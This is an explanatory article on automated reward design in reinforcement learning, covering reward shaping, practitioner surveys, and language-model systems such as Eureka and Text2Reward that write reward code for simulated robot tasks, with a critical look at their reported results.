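# Automated reward generation and the scalability of reinforcement learning: expert effort saved and transfer to new tasks and environments

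## Why is writing rewards by hand a bottleneck?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. For most of the field's history, engineers have written the rule that assigns the reward, coding it for one task at a time. In automated reward generation, either a language model writes the rule as code, or a model that takes in images and video scores the behaviour directly. Their developers claim that these methods save expert effort and carry over to new tasks. Judging those claims requires knowing what a reward is, why good ones are hard to write, and what "carrying over" could mean.

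### Agent, environment, policy, return

In reinforcement learning, a robot arm might be trained to open a cabinet door. The agent is the program that controls the arm. The environment is everything the program acts on, which here means the arm, the cabinet and the physics that connects them, usually in a simulator. At each step the agent observes the state (joint angles, the position of the handle, how far the door is open), picks an action (a set of motor commands) and receives the next state and a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. Training adjusts the policy, which in current systems is usually a neural network.

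Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formal version, a Markov decision process $M = (S, A, T, R, \gamma)$. Here $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions, $T$ the dynamics that determine which state follows which action, and $R$ the reward function. The last element, $\gamma$, is a discount factor, usually a little below 1. The agent's goal is to maximise the discounted return,

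$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t .$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 for opening the door adds 0.37 to the return if it comes at step 100 and 0.13 if it comes at step 200, so a faster policy scores higher. Training maximises the return, which is the discounted sum of rewards, not the reward at any single moment, and many experts get this wrong.

The task metric measures whether a policy does the job after training, and it is separate from the reward, which guides the policy during training. *DoorGym* (2019), a simulated environment for door opening, counts an attempt as a success if the robot opens the door by at least 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) within 20 seconds, and one of its metrics is the average success rate. A designer can use the same rule for both the reward and the metric.

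### Why success alone teaches so little

Using the metric as the reward gives the arm 1 when the door opens and 0 at every other step. This sparse reward has the advantage of expressing only the goal, but an untrained policy moves the arm more or less at random. Even if opening the door took only ten correct choices in a row from five possible actions, random behaviour would succeed about once in 9.8 million attempts. Until the first success, every attempt scores zero, so an algorithm that learns by favouring better attempts over worse ones has no better attempts to favour. More generally, Wiewiora (2011) states in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent that starts with low estimates of future reward may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach a goal for the first time.

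Sparse rewards often work on small problems but tend to do badly on robots. In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) trained policies on 29 simulated robot tasks and found that the task reward alone generally gave worse results than the benchmarks' hand-engineered rewards.

Those engineered rewards are dense, meaning they reward progress toward the goal as well as reaching it. *ManiSkill* (2021), a benchmark for robot manipulation, has a typical three-stage reward for opening cabinet doors. First, the reward increases as the arm's gripper gets closer to the handle. Once the gripper is near enough, the reward increases with the door's opening angle. When the door is open far enough, a penalty on its speed encourages the arm to leave it at rest.

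A simpler design adds everything up at every step. For the cabinet it might look like this:

$$r_t = -d_t + g_t + 2\theta_t - w\,e_t$$

The term $d_t$ is the distance from gripper to handle in metres (reach), $g_t$ is 1 while the gripper holds the handle and 0 otherwise (grasp), $\theta_t$ is the door's angle in radians (pull), and $e_t$ measures how hard the motors work (effort). The designer wants smooth, efficient motion, so the reward penalizes effort with weight $w$, which the designer must choose. The table uses invented but plausible numbers to compare three states the arm could settle into. It could rest half a metre away with no effort, grip the handle of the closed door ($e = 0.05$), or hold the door open at one radian ($e = 0.4$).

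| Reward per step | $w = 1$ | $w = 10$ | $w = 40$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest away from the cabinet | −0.5 | **−0.5** | **−0.5** |
| Grip the handle, door closed | 0.95 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Hold the door open | 2.6 | −1.0 | −13.0 |

Bold marks the weights at which doing nothing earns more than opening the door. At $w = 1$, the intended behaviour earns the most of the three. At $w = 10$, the arm does best by gripping the handle and freezing, and at $w = 40$, by never approaching the cabinet. Freezing overtakes opening at about $w = 5.7$. No designer could work out that threshold from the formula without already knowing how much effort the door takes.

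Real rewards have the same structure but more awkward numbers. *REvolve* (2024) lists the terms of a reward for a simulated hand that opens a door: a coefficient of 0.1 on the distance to the handle, 0.1 on the squared error in the door's angle, 0.00001 on the squared joint velocities, and bonuses of 2, 8 and 10 as the door passes set angles. The sparse version of the task needs two numbers, +10 for success and −0.1 otherwise.

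Lee and colleagues also asked twelve graduate students, with varying experience of machine learning and robotics, to write a reward in a short time for a simulated arm in a cabinet task. The students trained policies with their rewards, looked at videos and learning curves, and revised. The researchers then trained policies on the twelve final rewards with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and scored them on a scale where 1 is the result of the benchmark's own carefully engineered reward. The average, after dropping the top and bottom quarter of runs, was 0.44. Two of the rewards had the wrong sign on the distance term, so they rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. Three others resembled the expert reward but had different weights, and performed worse. One of these gave the penalty on actions a weight of 1, where the experts had used 7.5, but its other weights differed too,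 so the penalty alone may not explain the shortfall. The same twelve rewards averaged 0.94 under a training method that Lee and colleagues designed to be less sensitive to bad heuristics, which suggests that better learning algorithms could remove some of the burden of writing good rewards.

### Shaping with a guarantee

Adding terms to a reward to speed up learning is called reward shaping, and it carries an obvious danger: the extra terms may change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer chooses a potential function $\Phi(s)$, which gives every state a number for how promising it is, and adds to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ the term

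$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

(This $F$ is the usual symbol for the shaping term. Elsewhere $F$ stands for the task metric.)

For the cabinet, $\Phi$ could be minus the distance to the handle. Moving the gripper 10 centimetres closer then adds roughly 0.1 to the reward, and moving it back subtracts roughly 0.1. A bonus that rewarded every approach without penalizing retreat would let the arm collect reward forever by rocking back and forth.

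The guarantee follows from adding the terms up. Over an episode of $n$ steps every intermediate potential cancels, and the total discounted shaping reward comes to

$$\gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero in the final state, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends on where the episode started and not on anything the agent did, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal. Müller and Kudenko point out that the condition on the final state also applies to episodes that a simulator cuts off after a fixed number of steps.

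The theorem does not cover how fast the agent learns. Wiewiora proved that potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting the agent with different initial estimates of future reward, and poor estimates can make learning very slow. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent on a 25-by-25 grid the best potential possible in principle, the true value of each state. The agent converged quickly when its initial estimates were zero, but had not converged after 100,000 steps when they were −1 or 1.

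Potential-based shaping has had discouraging results on robots. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, it did no better than the sparse or task-only reward across the 29 benchmark tasks, and it averaged 0.00 on the students' twelve cabinet rewards. However, they used each existing heuristic reward as the potential, and a potential designed for the purpose might have done better. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful robot learning has relied on direct shaping without the guarantee. The review *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also observes that even with a theorem of this kind, someone still has to come up with the potential.

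### The reward design problem

The engineer's task has a compact formal statement. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, which presents a system that uses a language model to write reward code, adopt it from earlier work by Singh and colleagues. Let $M$ be the environment without a reward, $\mathcal{R}$ the set of reward functions under consideration, $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ the policy that a given learning algorithm produces when it trains on reward $R$, and $F$ the task metric, which gives any policy a score. The problem is to find

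$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} F(\mathcal{A}_M(R)).$$

Under this definition, the best reward is the one that trains the policy with the highest score on the metric, even if the reward does not resemble the metric.

Two difficulties sit inside the formula. One is that the designer can learn the value of a candidate reward only by training a policy on it and testing the result. This produces the loop that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes: propose a reward, train, evaluate, revise, repeat. (Its authors mention a nickname for the manual version, "graduate student descent".)

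Which reward works best also depends on the learning algorithm and its settings. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) measured this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, using a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent must eat as often as possible but can eat only when it is not thirsty. They trained agents on 5,196 different rewards, ranked the rewards by the task metric, then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked them again. The rankings were almost unrelated, with rank correlations from 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 would mean identical order. Across four learning algorithms, with 107 rewards, the correlations ran from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward scored 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another.

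They used the smaller set because training an agent with the neural-network algorithms took 3 to 11 minutes, even on this toy grid. At three minutes per run, ten runs for each of the 5,196 rewards would have taken one machine 108 days.

### What practitioners report

The most cited evidence about how people write rewards is a survey in the appendix of the same paper. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners from the AI research divisions of two Fortune 500 companies and from two US research universities, all of whom had designed a reward within the past year. Half had most recently worked on a robotics task. When asked about their latest reward, 22 of the 24 (92%) said they had refined it by trial and error. Eighteen had judged their rewards by watching the trained agent, and 15 had started from a reward that someone else had written.

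Ma and colleagues cite this survey for the 92% and for a second figure, that 89% of respondents called their rewards sub-optimal. The second figure does not appear in the survey paper and does not fit its data. The relevant question was whether respondents had observed suboptimal behaviour after training, and they could tick several answers. Four of the 24 respondents ticked "No", so at most 20 (83%) reported any. The 89% probably comes from counting ticks instead of people, since 31 of the 35 ticks went to "Yes" answers. The question was also about problems that came up along the way, most of which respondents then tried to fix, and not about the quality of their final rewards.

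Even the sound figure comes from a small sample of 24 volunteers, who were not asked how many hours the work took. The survey shows that trial and error is normal, but not how long it takes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found the same practice in another field. Researchers who had published driving systems were asked how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight who described their process had set up a weighted sum and adjusted it by hand until the policy was satisfactory.

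A separate experiment by Booth and colleagues shows how writing rewards by hand goes wrong. They gave 30 people an hour each to train the best agent they could on the eating-and-drinking grid. The participants counted as experts, but by a fairly loose standard. Seventeen were PhD students, and seven were advanced undergraduates who had research experience or had taken a course in reinforcement learning. The sparse reward would have worked with any of the available algorithms, yet 97% of participants added shaping. Fifty-three percent submitted a reward whose best policy was not the best policy for the task in at least some layouts of the grid.

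The most common mistake was to rank states by how good they seemed and set rewards accordingly. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that being hungry but not thirsty was better than the reverse, and that being both was worst. The agent received a reward of 0.3 for each step it was hungry but not thirsty, so the optimal policy was to stand at the water and drink indefinitely. The participant had made judgements that seemed sensible for individual moments, without accounting for how rewards add up over time. This is an instance of reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward in a way the designer did not intend.

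### Scalability, and three meanings of "generalises"

Writing rewards by hand limits scalability because the work has to be repeated for new tasks. A practical measure of scalability is how much more expert time and computing each additional task requires after a team has built its simulator and chosen its learning algorithm. With handwritten rewards, both can stay high however many tasks the team has finished. Some work carries over between similar tasks. *ManiSkill* uses the same three-stage template for opening cabinet doors and drawers, replacing the door's angle with the drawer's opening distance. But pushing a chair needed a different template, and every new set of weights has to be tested by training again.

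Automated methods promise to lower this cost, and their developers often add that the methods generalise. The word covers at least three different claims.

(a) The same procedure works on a new task when it is run again. For example, a system that has produced a reward for the cabinet door receives a description of a chair-pushing task and produces a new reward. Only the procedure needs to carry over from the first task, and each new task requires another run. The evidence for this claim is the number of tasks on which the procedure succeeded.

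(b) A finished reward works in a changed environment. The reward for the cabinet door stays the same when the door becomes heavier, the handle changes shape, or a different arm does the pulling, though someone may retrain the policy. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) explains that this often fails because designers make sure the reward works in the training scenarios they think of, and the same reward can then produce unwanted behaviour in a scenario they had not considered. In the grid experiment, for example, 83% of the participants' rewards were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% were valid when they were in opposite corners, although only the distance had changed.

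(c) A reward model scores tasks it was not trained on. The model is a trained network that outputs the reward, for instance by estimating from video how close a robot arm is to finishing its task. The claim is that a model trained on doors and drawers can also score an arm that folds a towel, without new reward code or further training. Testing this requires tasks that were absent from the model's training data, and a check that its scores are good enough to train a policy on.

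Success in one sense is weak evidence of success in the others. A procedure could write a working reward for each of a hundred tasks, and all of those rewards could still fail when the environment changed, for example if a door's hinge were moved to the other side.

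## How does a language model write a reward, and on how many tasks did it work?

Researchers automated parts of reward design more than a decade before language models could write usable code. Their programs carried out the designer's trial and error. The results depended mostly on which rewards the programs could propose.

### Reward search before language models

Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, used genetic programming to search for rewards in a version of the eating-and-drinking grid that Booth and colleagues later gave to their 30 participants. Genetic programming keeps a population of small programs, scores each one, and makes the next generation from altered copies of the better ones. Each program computed a reward from the agent's hunger and thirst, and its score was how much an agent that learned from that reward ate over its lifetime,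 across different layouts of food and water. The evolved rewards beat both the plain task reward and the best reward from an earlier brute-force search over a coarse list of values. Adding input variables that held only random numbers slowed the search relatively little. Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, suggested that such a search might be particularly useful when an agent may land in any of several environments, when the environment changes over time, or when the agent has little time to learn.

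Later work at Google took on harder tasks but searched a much narrower space. *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (Chiang, Faust and colleagues, 2018) trained a wheeled robot to drive to a nearby goal without hitting anything. The researchers fixed six reward terms: a constant for each step, the distance to the goal, collisions, turning speed, clearance from obstacles, and arrival. The search chose only their weights. It trained an agent with each set of weights, measured how often the agent reached its goal, and used the results to pick the next set. A second search then chose the size of the neural network. In simulated office buildings far larger than the training floor, the final policies succeeded 26% more often than comparison methods.

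*Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) applied the same method to four standard simulated walking and standing tasks, training up to 1,000 agents per search. The largest gain came on the hardest task, a running humanoid. With one learning algorithm, searching over reward weights gave a result 489% better than searching over the algorithm's own settings. On a task where the humanoid has to stand up, it jumped and fell over in a loop when the search maximised the benchmark's standard score, but rose steadily to just above kneeling when the search maximised height.

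Ma and colleagues, who built Eureka, describe earlier evolutionary searches as limited to parameters inside a given template. That description fits the Google work but not Niekum's, which searched over whole programs, though only on a toy grid. Nobody had yet searched over whole programs on a hard robot task, where a random change to a program is very unlikely to improve it. A language model trained on a great deal of code can propose changes that are much better than random ones.

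### Filling in a form

The first of the well-known language-model systems, described in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023), kept the fixed list of reward terms. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, chose which terms to switch on and set their target values.

Suppose a user types "Open the drawer" to a simulated robot arm with a five-fingered hand. GPT-4 first fills in a form that the researchers wrote for this robot. The form has blanks for the thing the palm should move close to, for which object should be near which other object, and for whether the drawer or the tap should end up open or closed. A second prompt asks GPT-4 to translate the completed form into calls to a short list of ready-made functions, each of which adds one term to the reward:

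$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i \, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

The term $r_i$ is the difference between the current state and the target $\psi_i$, $n_i$ turns that difference into a nonnegative penalty, and $w_i$ is the penalty's weight. The drawer task needs only two calls, and with the default weights the reward is about $-5d^2 - 10(1-q)^2$, where $d$ is the distance from palm to handle and $q$ is how far the drawer is open, from 0 to 1.

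When Yu and colleagues left out the form and asked for the function calls directly, GPT-4 often wrote only the second term. The reward then favoured an open drawer but not moving the hand near the handle.

The system passed the reward to a planner instead of using it to train a policy. The planner simulates short sequences of actions, starts on the best one, and plans again a moment later. This is fast enough for a user to watch and make corrections, and Yu and colleagues got a four-legged robot to moonwalk with four instructions. Because no policy was trained, their results provide little direct evidence about whether such rewards are good for reinforcement learning.

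Yu and colleagues tested 17 tasks, nine with the four-legged robot and eight with the robot hand. For each task they generated ten rewards and ran each one 50 times. The system reliably handled 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for a version in which GPT-4 called ready-made movements instead of setting rewards. They acknowledge that someone has to write a new template for each type of robot body, and that the fixed terms do not allow a reward that changes over time. The prompts also contain a good deal of human knowledge. For example, the prompt for the four-legged robot gives its torso height on four feet (0.3 metres) and on two (0.65 metres).

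### Free-form code, with human comments

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) drops the list of terms and has GPT-4 write the reward as ordinary Python, so the reward can use if-else stages, measure distances to an object's whole surface, or combine variables in any formula. An expert still has to summarize the environment as Python classes that list what the code can read, such as the gripper's position, the angle of a cabinet door, and a test for whether the robot is holding something. The prompt also lists the usual parts of a manipulation reward and includes advice to write it in stages. The system then runs the code and returns any error message to GPT-4 for correction, which reduced the share of faulty rewards from 10% to almost none.

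The researchers tried this on 17 manipulation tasks, ten from the MetaWorld benchmark and seven from ManiSkill2. They trained policies on the generated rewards and on the benchmarks' expert rewards. The generated rewards did about as well or better on 13 tasks, including four where they did better in either success rate or speed of learning.

On one of the four tasks, opening a cabinet door, policies learned faster with GPT-4's reward than with the expert reward. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4 had left out the last stage of the expert reward, which encourages the robot to bring the door to rest. At least some of the improvement therefore came from requiring less of the robot.

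In some runs the prompt also included an example, the expert reward for the most similar other task. This usually helped, because GPT-4 then copied the example's staged structure. In two cube tasks, it most likely copied the example's weights too. In the published code, the expert reward for picking up a cube and moving it to a goal gives 5 for success and 1 for a grasp, while the expert reward for just lifting the cube gives 2.25 and 0.25. The generated rewards swap these numbers, giving 2.25 and 0.25 for moving the cube and 5 and 1 for lifting it. Xie and colleagues observe that the generated reward for moving the cube had the same structure as the expert's but different weights, and they instead take this as a sign that language models can tune weights.

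MetaWorld had been public since 2019, so GPT-4 may also have benefited from seeing its expert rewards in training. This is less of a concern for the six locomotion tasks, because no expert rewards existed for them. These tasks included making a one-legged robot do a backflip and a four-legged robot wave a leg. Success rates were 94% to 100% in 100 attempts at each task, although the researchers themselves judged success by watching videos.

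Text2Reward can also revise a reward after a person comments on a video of the trained robot. When told to lie down, the four-legged robot ended up on its back. After a comment that its torso was the wrong way up, GPT-4 rewrote the reward, and the robot lay down correctly under the new policy. On a harder task, stacking one cube on another, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when the first reward had been written with an example, and by less when it had been written without one. Xie and colleagues wrote the comments themselves, using only what an ordinary user could see, but they presumably knew better than most users what to look for.

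### Eureka, step by step

Eureka gives the language model the simulator's own code instead of the expert's summary, and an automatic report on how training went instead of the human comments.

To write a reward for opening a cabinet, GPT-4 receives a one-line description of the task and the simulator code that computes what the agent observes, but no existing reward. The rest of the prompt is the same for every task. It contains instructions to write a function that returns the total reward and the value of each term, and a suggestion to keep terms in a fixed range, for instance with exponentials.

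GPT-4 then writes 16 candidate rewards independently. Some crash, which is one reason to request so many. If each had a 50% chance of crashing, the chance of all 16 crashing would be 1 in 65,536. In every environment Ma and colleagues tried, the first batch contained at least one reward that ran.

Next, the system trains a policy from scratch on each working candidate and scores the policy with the task metric, which a person has to supply. The highest-scoring candidate goes forward to the next round.

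The system records the value of every reward term, and of the metric, at regular points during training and gives them to GPT-4 as text, because GPT-4 could not tell what to change from a score alone. Ma and colleagues call this reward reflection. The prompt instructs GPT-4 to rescale, rewrite or remove a term that hardly changes, and to scale down a term that is much larger than the others. In one run with a running humanoid, the term for speed rose from 1.05 to 204 while the term for upright posture stayed at about 3.3. GPT-4 noted that the posture term was having little effect, rescaled both terms and added a penalty on energy. The humanoid's score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

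GPT-4 then writes another 16 candidates, with the best reward and its report in the prompt. Each search lasts five rounds, and GPT-4 runs five searches from scratch in case one goes badly. This produces up to 400 candidates for each task, nearly all of which need a training run.

### One edit in detail

Ma and colleagues show one generated reward with its later revisions marked. In this task, a robot hand must turn an object to a target orientation. In the table, $\delta$ measures how far the object is from that orientation, $d$ is the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip, and $v$ is how fast the object is spinning.

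| Term | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | $e^{-20\delta}$ | $e^{-30\delta}$ |
| Distance | $d$ | $e^{-10d}$, capped at 1 |
| Spin | none | $e^{-5(v-0.5)}$ if $v > 0.5$, otherwise 0 |
| Total | rotation + distance | 0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × distance − 0.2 × spin |

The revised rotation term is stricter. It is still 1 for a perfectly aligned object, but at $\delta = 0.05$ it is now 0.22 instead of 0.37, so the policy gains more reward by correcting the remaining misalignment.

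The change to the distance term corrects a mistake. The first version added the raw distance to the reward, which meant that the hand earned more by keeping its fingertips away from the object. Two of the graduate students in the experiment by Lee and colleagues made the same error. In the revised version the term is largest when a fingertip is at the object and falls towards zero with distance. (The cap does nothing, since $e^{-10d}$ is never above 1.)

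The spin term, the strangest of the three, is supposed to discourage the hand from spinning the object too fast, but its formula is largest just above the threshold and shrinks as the speed goes up. It is 0.95 at $v = 0.51$ and 0.007 at $v = 1.5$, so the policy loses nearly 0.2 per step for spinning just above the threshold and almost nothing for spinning fast. GPT-4 used the same formula, with different constants, in a logged run on this task, and explained it as a penalty for large angular velocities. The score still went up, from 9.29 successful turns in a row to 10.43.

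The search doesn't check whether each term in a reward works as described. It only selects the candidate whose policy scores best. Since each candidate gets only one training run, a rise like this one could be partly or wholly luck. Selecting by score makes the method robust to bad code, because most bad ideas lose, but a winning reward can still contain parts that make no sense.

### What Eureka achieved

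In 2023, Ma and colleagues reported testing Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten robot bodies, including a quadcopter, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. Nine tasks came with the simulator Isaac Gym. The other 20, from a separate benchmark, involve a pair of robot hands that pour from a kettle, open scissors or throw an object from one to the other. The researchers who designed the tasks had already written rewards for all 29.

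Eureka matched or beat these experts on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, which is 24 of 29, or 83%. The paper's headline figure is also 83%, but it is described as the share of tasks on which Eureka outperformed the experts, so it appears to count ties as wins.

The second headline is an average improvement of 52%, and it needs some unpacking. The tasks have different metrics (success rate, speed, time without falling), so Ma and colleagues convert them to a common scale:

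$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{Eureka} - \text{sparse}}{|\text{human} - \text{sparse}|}$$

"Sparse" is the result of training on the task metric. If the success rate is 20% with the sparse reward, 60% with the expert reward and 80% with the Eureka reward, the normalised score is (80 − 20)/(60 − 20), or 1.5. A score of 1 means that Eureka improved on the sparse reward by as much as the expert did, and an average improvement of 52% corresponds to a mean score of 1.52.

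Scores on this scale become very large when the expert reward barely improves on the sparse one. One Eureka reward for the cabinet task scored 11.98. It has a term for the gripper's distance to the handle and one for the fingers' distance, neither of which can exceed 1. Its third term is $e^{20x}$, where $x$ is how far the drawer is open. That term is 1 when the drawer is closed and about 2,440 at $x = 0.39$, where the task counts as done. Few engineers would write such a lopsided reward, and its values during training were slightly negatively correlated with those of the expert reward. The part of the 11.98 above 3 would add 31 percentage points to a plain average over 29 tasks.

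Ma and colleagues therefore limited each score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. The upper limit lowers the 52% figure, but the lower limit raises it, because a reward that did much worse than the sparse one scores 0, the same as one that matched it.

Eureka had both a disadvantage and an advantage in its comparison with the human experts. The settings of the learning algorithm had been tuned to make the human rewards work well, and Ma and colleagues left them unchanged, as Xie and colleagues did for Text2Reward. This is a real handicap, since Booth and colleagues found that the ranking of rewards can change completely with the settings. But Eureka picked its winner from hundreds of candidates using the same metric that decided the comparison, while the experts had one entry each and may also have cared about things the metric leaves out, such as smooth movement. Ma and colleagues retrained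 the final rewards five times, which removes most of the luck from the single runs used in the search. Their result shows that a long automated search beats a published human reward, but not what the same experts could have done with 400 tries.

Some of the other experiments tell us more about why the method works, because they changed one thing at a time. Sampling 32 rewards in a single round gave worse results than two rounds of 16, so revision helps even when the number of attempts is the same. When GPT-4 was given only the task metric, without the report on individual reward terms, the normalised score fell by 28.6%, with larger drops on the more complex robots. That figure covers only the nine Isaac Gym tasks and averages over restarts, while the main results use the best restart. The older GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4 but still matched or beat the experts on most of the Isaac Gym tasks.

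Ma and colleagues also ran Yu and colleagues' form-filling method on all 29 tasks, giving it terms modelled on those in the human rewards. It kept up on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but fell far behind on the two-handed ones. Hands trained with its reward for the kettle task succeeded 7% of the time.

The expert reward for the kettle did little better, with a success rate of 11%. When Eureka started from that reward instead of from scratch, one round of revision raised the rate to 91%. On every task where Ma and colleagues tried this, it did better than both the human reward and Eureka alone. They suggest that designers usually know which variables matter but are less good at combining them, which would fit the weighting mistakes in the students' cabinet rewards.

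Two further demonstrations relied on people for more than the task metric. In the first, a simulated hand learned to spin a pen between its fingers, which Ma and colleagues describe as new at the time. Eureka wrote the reward, but the researchers divided the training into two stages. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, then to follow the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. A policy trained with the same reward on the second stage alone could not complete a single spin. In the second, a person's comments in everyday language replaced the automatic report while a humanoid learned to run. Twenty students compared videos, and a large majority preferred this humanoid, which ran a bit slower, to the one trained with the best fully automatic reward. The automatic search had maximised speed because speed was the task metric.

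### Which kind of generalisation this is

These results support meaning (a), that the same procedure works on a new task when someone runs it again. The support is strong for Eureka by the field's standards, because one prompt, with no examples or task-specific hints, produced competitive rewards for very different robots. Ma and colleagues also moved it to another simulator, MuJoCo, changing only one formatting tip, and the humanoid ran faster with the generated reward than with the official one (7.68 against 5.92). The evidence is limited, though, to benchmark tasks in which people had already built the environment and exposed its state as readable variables.

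The results provide almost no evidence for the other two meanings. Each of the 29 tasks had its own search and reward, and the main comparison tested each reward in the environment it was generated for. The pen task comes closest to an exception because one reward served both stages of training, but the hand, the pen and the physics stayed the same. The experiments left it to later work to test whether a generated reward still works under different physics or on a real robot. *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) classes Eureka as tested in simulation and its successor, DrEureka, as tested on real robots. Other work has changed the search itself. *EvoRS* (2026), for example, revises the reward while the policy is still training. As for meaning (c), Eureka's output is code that refers to one simulator's variables, such as the position of a cabinet drawer,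 so it cannot score a task that lacks those variables.

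## How much expert work is left?

Eureka automates the trial and error of reward design, but a person still has to prepare everything the search works with. For a robot that opens a cabinet, this includes a simulator with the arm, the cabinet and the physics of contact between them. Someone also has to decide what the policy observes, which motor commands it can give, how each attempt starts and when it ends. The simulator's code has to expose quantities such as the gripper's position and how far the drawer is open, because a generated reward can only use variables available in the code.

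Someone then writes the task description, which can be a single sentence, and the task metric, which has to be code. Someone also chooses the learning algorithm, its settings and the length of training. After the search, someone should watch the winning policy, because it can score well on the metric and still behave badly.

Benchmark tasks come with nearly all of this, so the results of Ma and colleagues don't include the work of setting it up. For a new task on a new robot, that work could easily take longer than writing the reward.

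### Has anyone measured the hours?

No published study appears to have compared how long experts take with and without these tools, which would be the best evidence that the tools save expert time. Papers often cite Booth and colleagues' survey of 24 practitioners instead, although it did not ask about hours. *ROOT* (2026), which presents a recent reward-search system, still repeats the survey's 92% figure along with the mistaken 89%.

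Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, give one reason for the gap. Most reward-design tools, including those that use language models, have to train policies, and this takes too long for an interactive study. (It would not stop researchers from logging the hours people actually worked.)

They studied a tool that gives instant feedback instead. Eleven practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, tuned the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated vehicle that has to land between two flags. The practitioners watched 15 pairs of video clips, knowing which clip in each pair an expert preferred. Each time they changed the weights, they saw the total reward each clip would earn. Six of them also received a score from −1 to 1 for how well their reward agreed with the expert's preferences.

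The six who received the score changed their weights 44 times on average and reported a 30% lower workload than the other five, who averaged 50 changes. Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts for the group with the score and 20% for the group without it. The 20% has a standard error of 20 percentage points. With five people, that is only possible if one reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did, even though trained practitioners had adjusted them dozens of times. This is good evidence that tuning weights by hand is hard, but the study did not involve a language model.

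Researchers have timed reward design in settings where people could see results immediately. In the user study of *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), participants tuned four weights that controlled how a robot arm moved around a person, a vase and a table, and could simulate the motion after each change. They finished significantly faster when they designed a separate reward for each environment than when they designed one reward for all of them at once. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), 11 practitioners chose between finished rewards in sessions of about 90 minutes. Neither study tested a language-model tool.

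*CaP-X* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that control robot arms, provides the closest thing to an estimate of expert time for hard robot tasks. Its human-written code for inserting a peg and for passing an object from one arm to another took two to three weeks per task to develop. That code controls the robot directly, so the time is only a rough guide to how long it would take to write a reward.

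### Letting the model write the metric

The metric has attracted the most criticism of the remaining inputs, because the search cannot run without it and writing it takes some expertise. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (Heng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) notes that the description and the metric may come from different people. For example, a user asks for a humanoid to stand up, and an expert writes code that counts success when the torso is above a certain height. If the description and metric don't match, the language model designs a reward for one goal and the search selects for another. Heng and colleagues have a second language model reconcile them before the search begins, though this step on its own improved results only marginally. If a task has no metric, the same model writes one, using the metric of another task in the same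 environment as an example, so the expert only has to write one metric per environment.

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) goes further with LEARN-Opt, a system meant to need neither a human metric nor the simulator's source code. The paper illustrates how awkward metrics can be with Eureka's metric for the ant, a four-legged simulated robot that has to run. The metric uses an internal variable that does not appear in the observation code. Cardenoso and Caarls had to call another of the simulator's internal functions to replace it with plain forward speed.

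A LEARN-Opt user supplies two texts. One states the objective, for example that the ant should run forward as fast as possible. The other describes the system: what the agent observes and controls, and how attempts start and end.

A language model first turns the description into a list that names each number the agent observes or controls, so that later code can find values such as the forward speed. Another prompt produces a batch of candidate rewards, and code that fails simple tests goes back for repair. The simulator then trains a policy on each candidate, runs the policy, and records its observations and actions in a table.

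Next, LEARN-Opt writes its own metrics. It prompts a language model to reason step by step about what good behaviour would look like and to propose a numerical measurement. It then prompts the model to turn the proposal into Python, test the code on the recorded data, and write a second function that ranks the candidates by their results. Cardenoso and Caarls call the two functions together an analyser, and LEARN-Opt builds three. For the ant, one analyser might measure average forward speed, another the distance covered before a fall, and the third forward speed minus sideways drift. The analysers choose a winner by majority vote, each voting for the candidate it ranks highest. LEARN-Opt gives the winner and its measurements back to the model, which writes variations on it. This continues for five rounds of eight candidates, with the same three analysers throughout.

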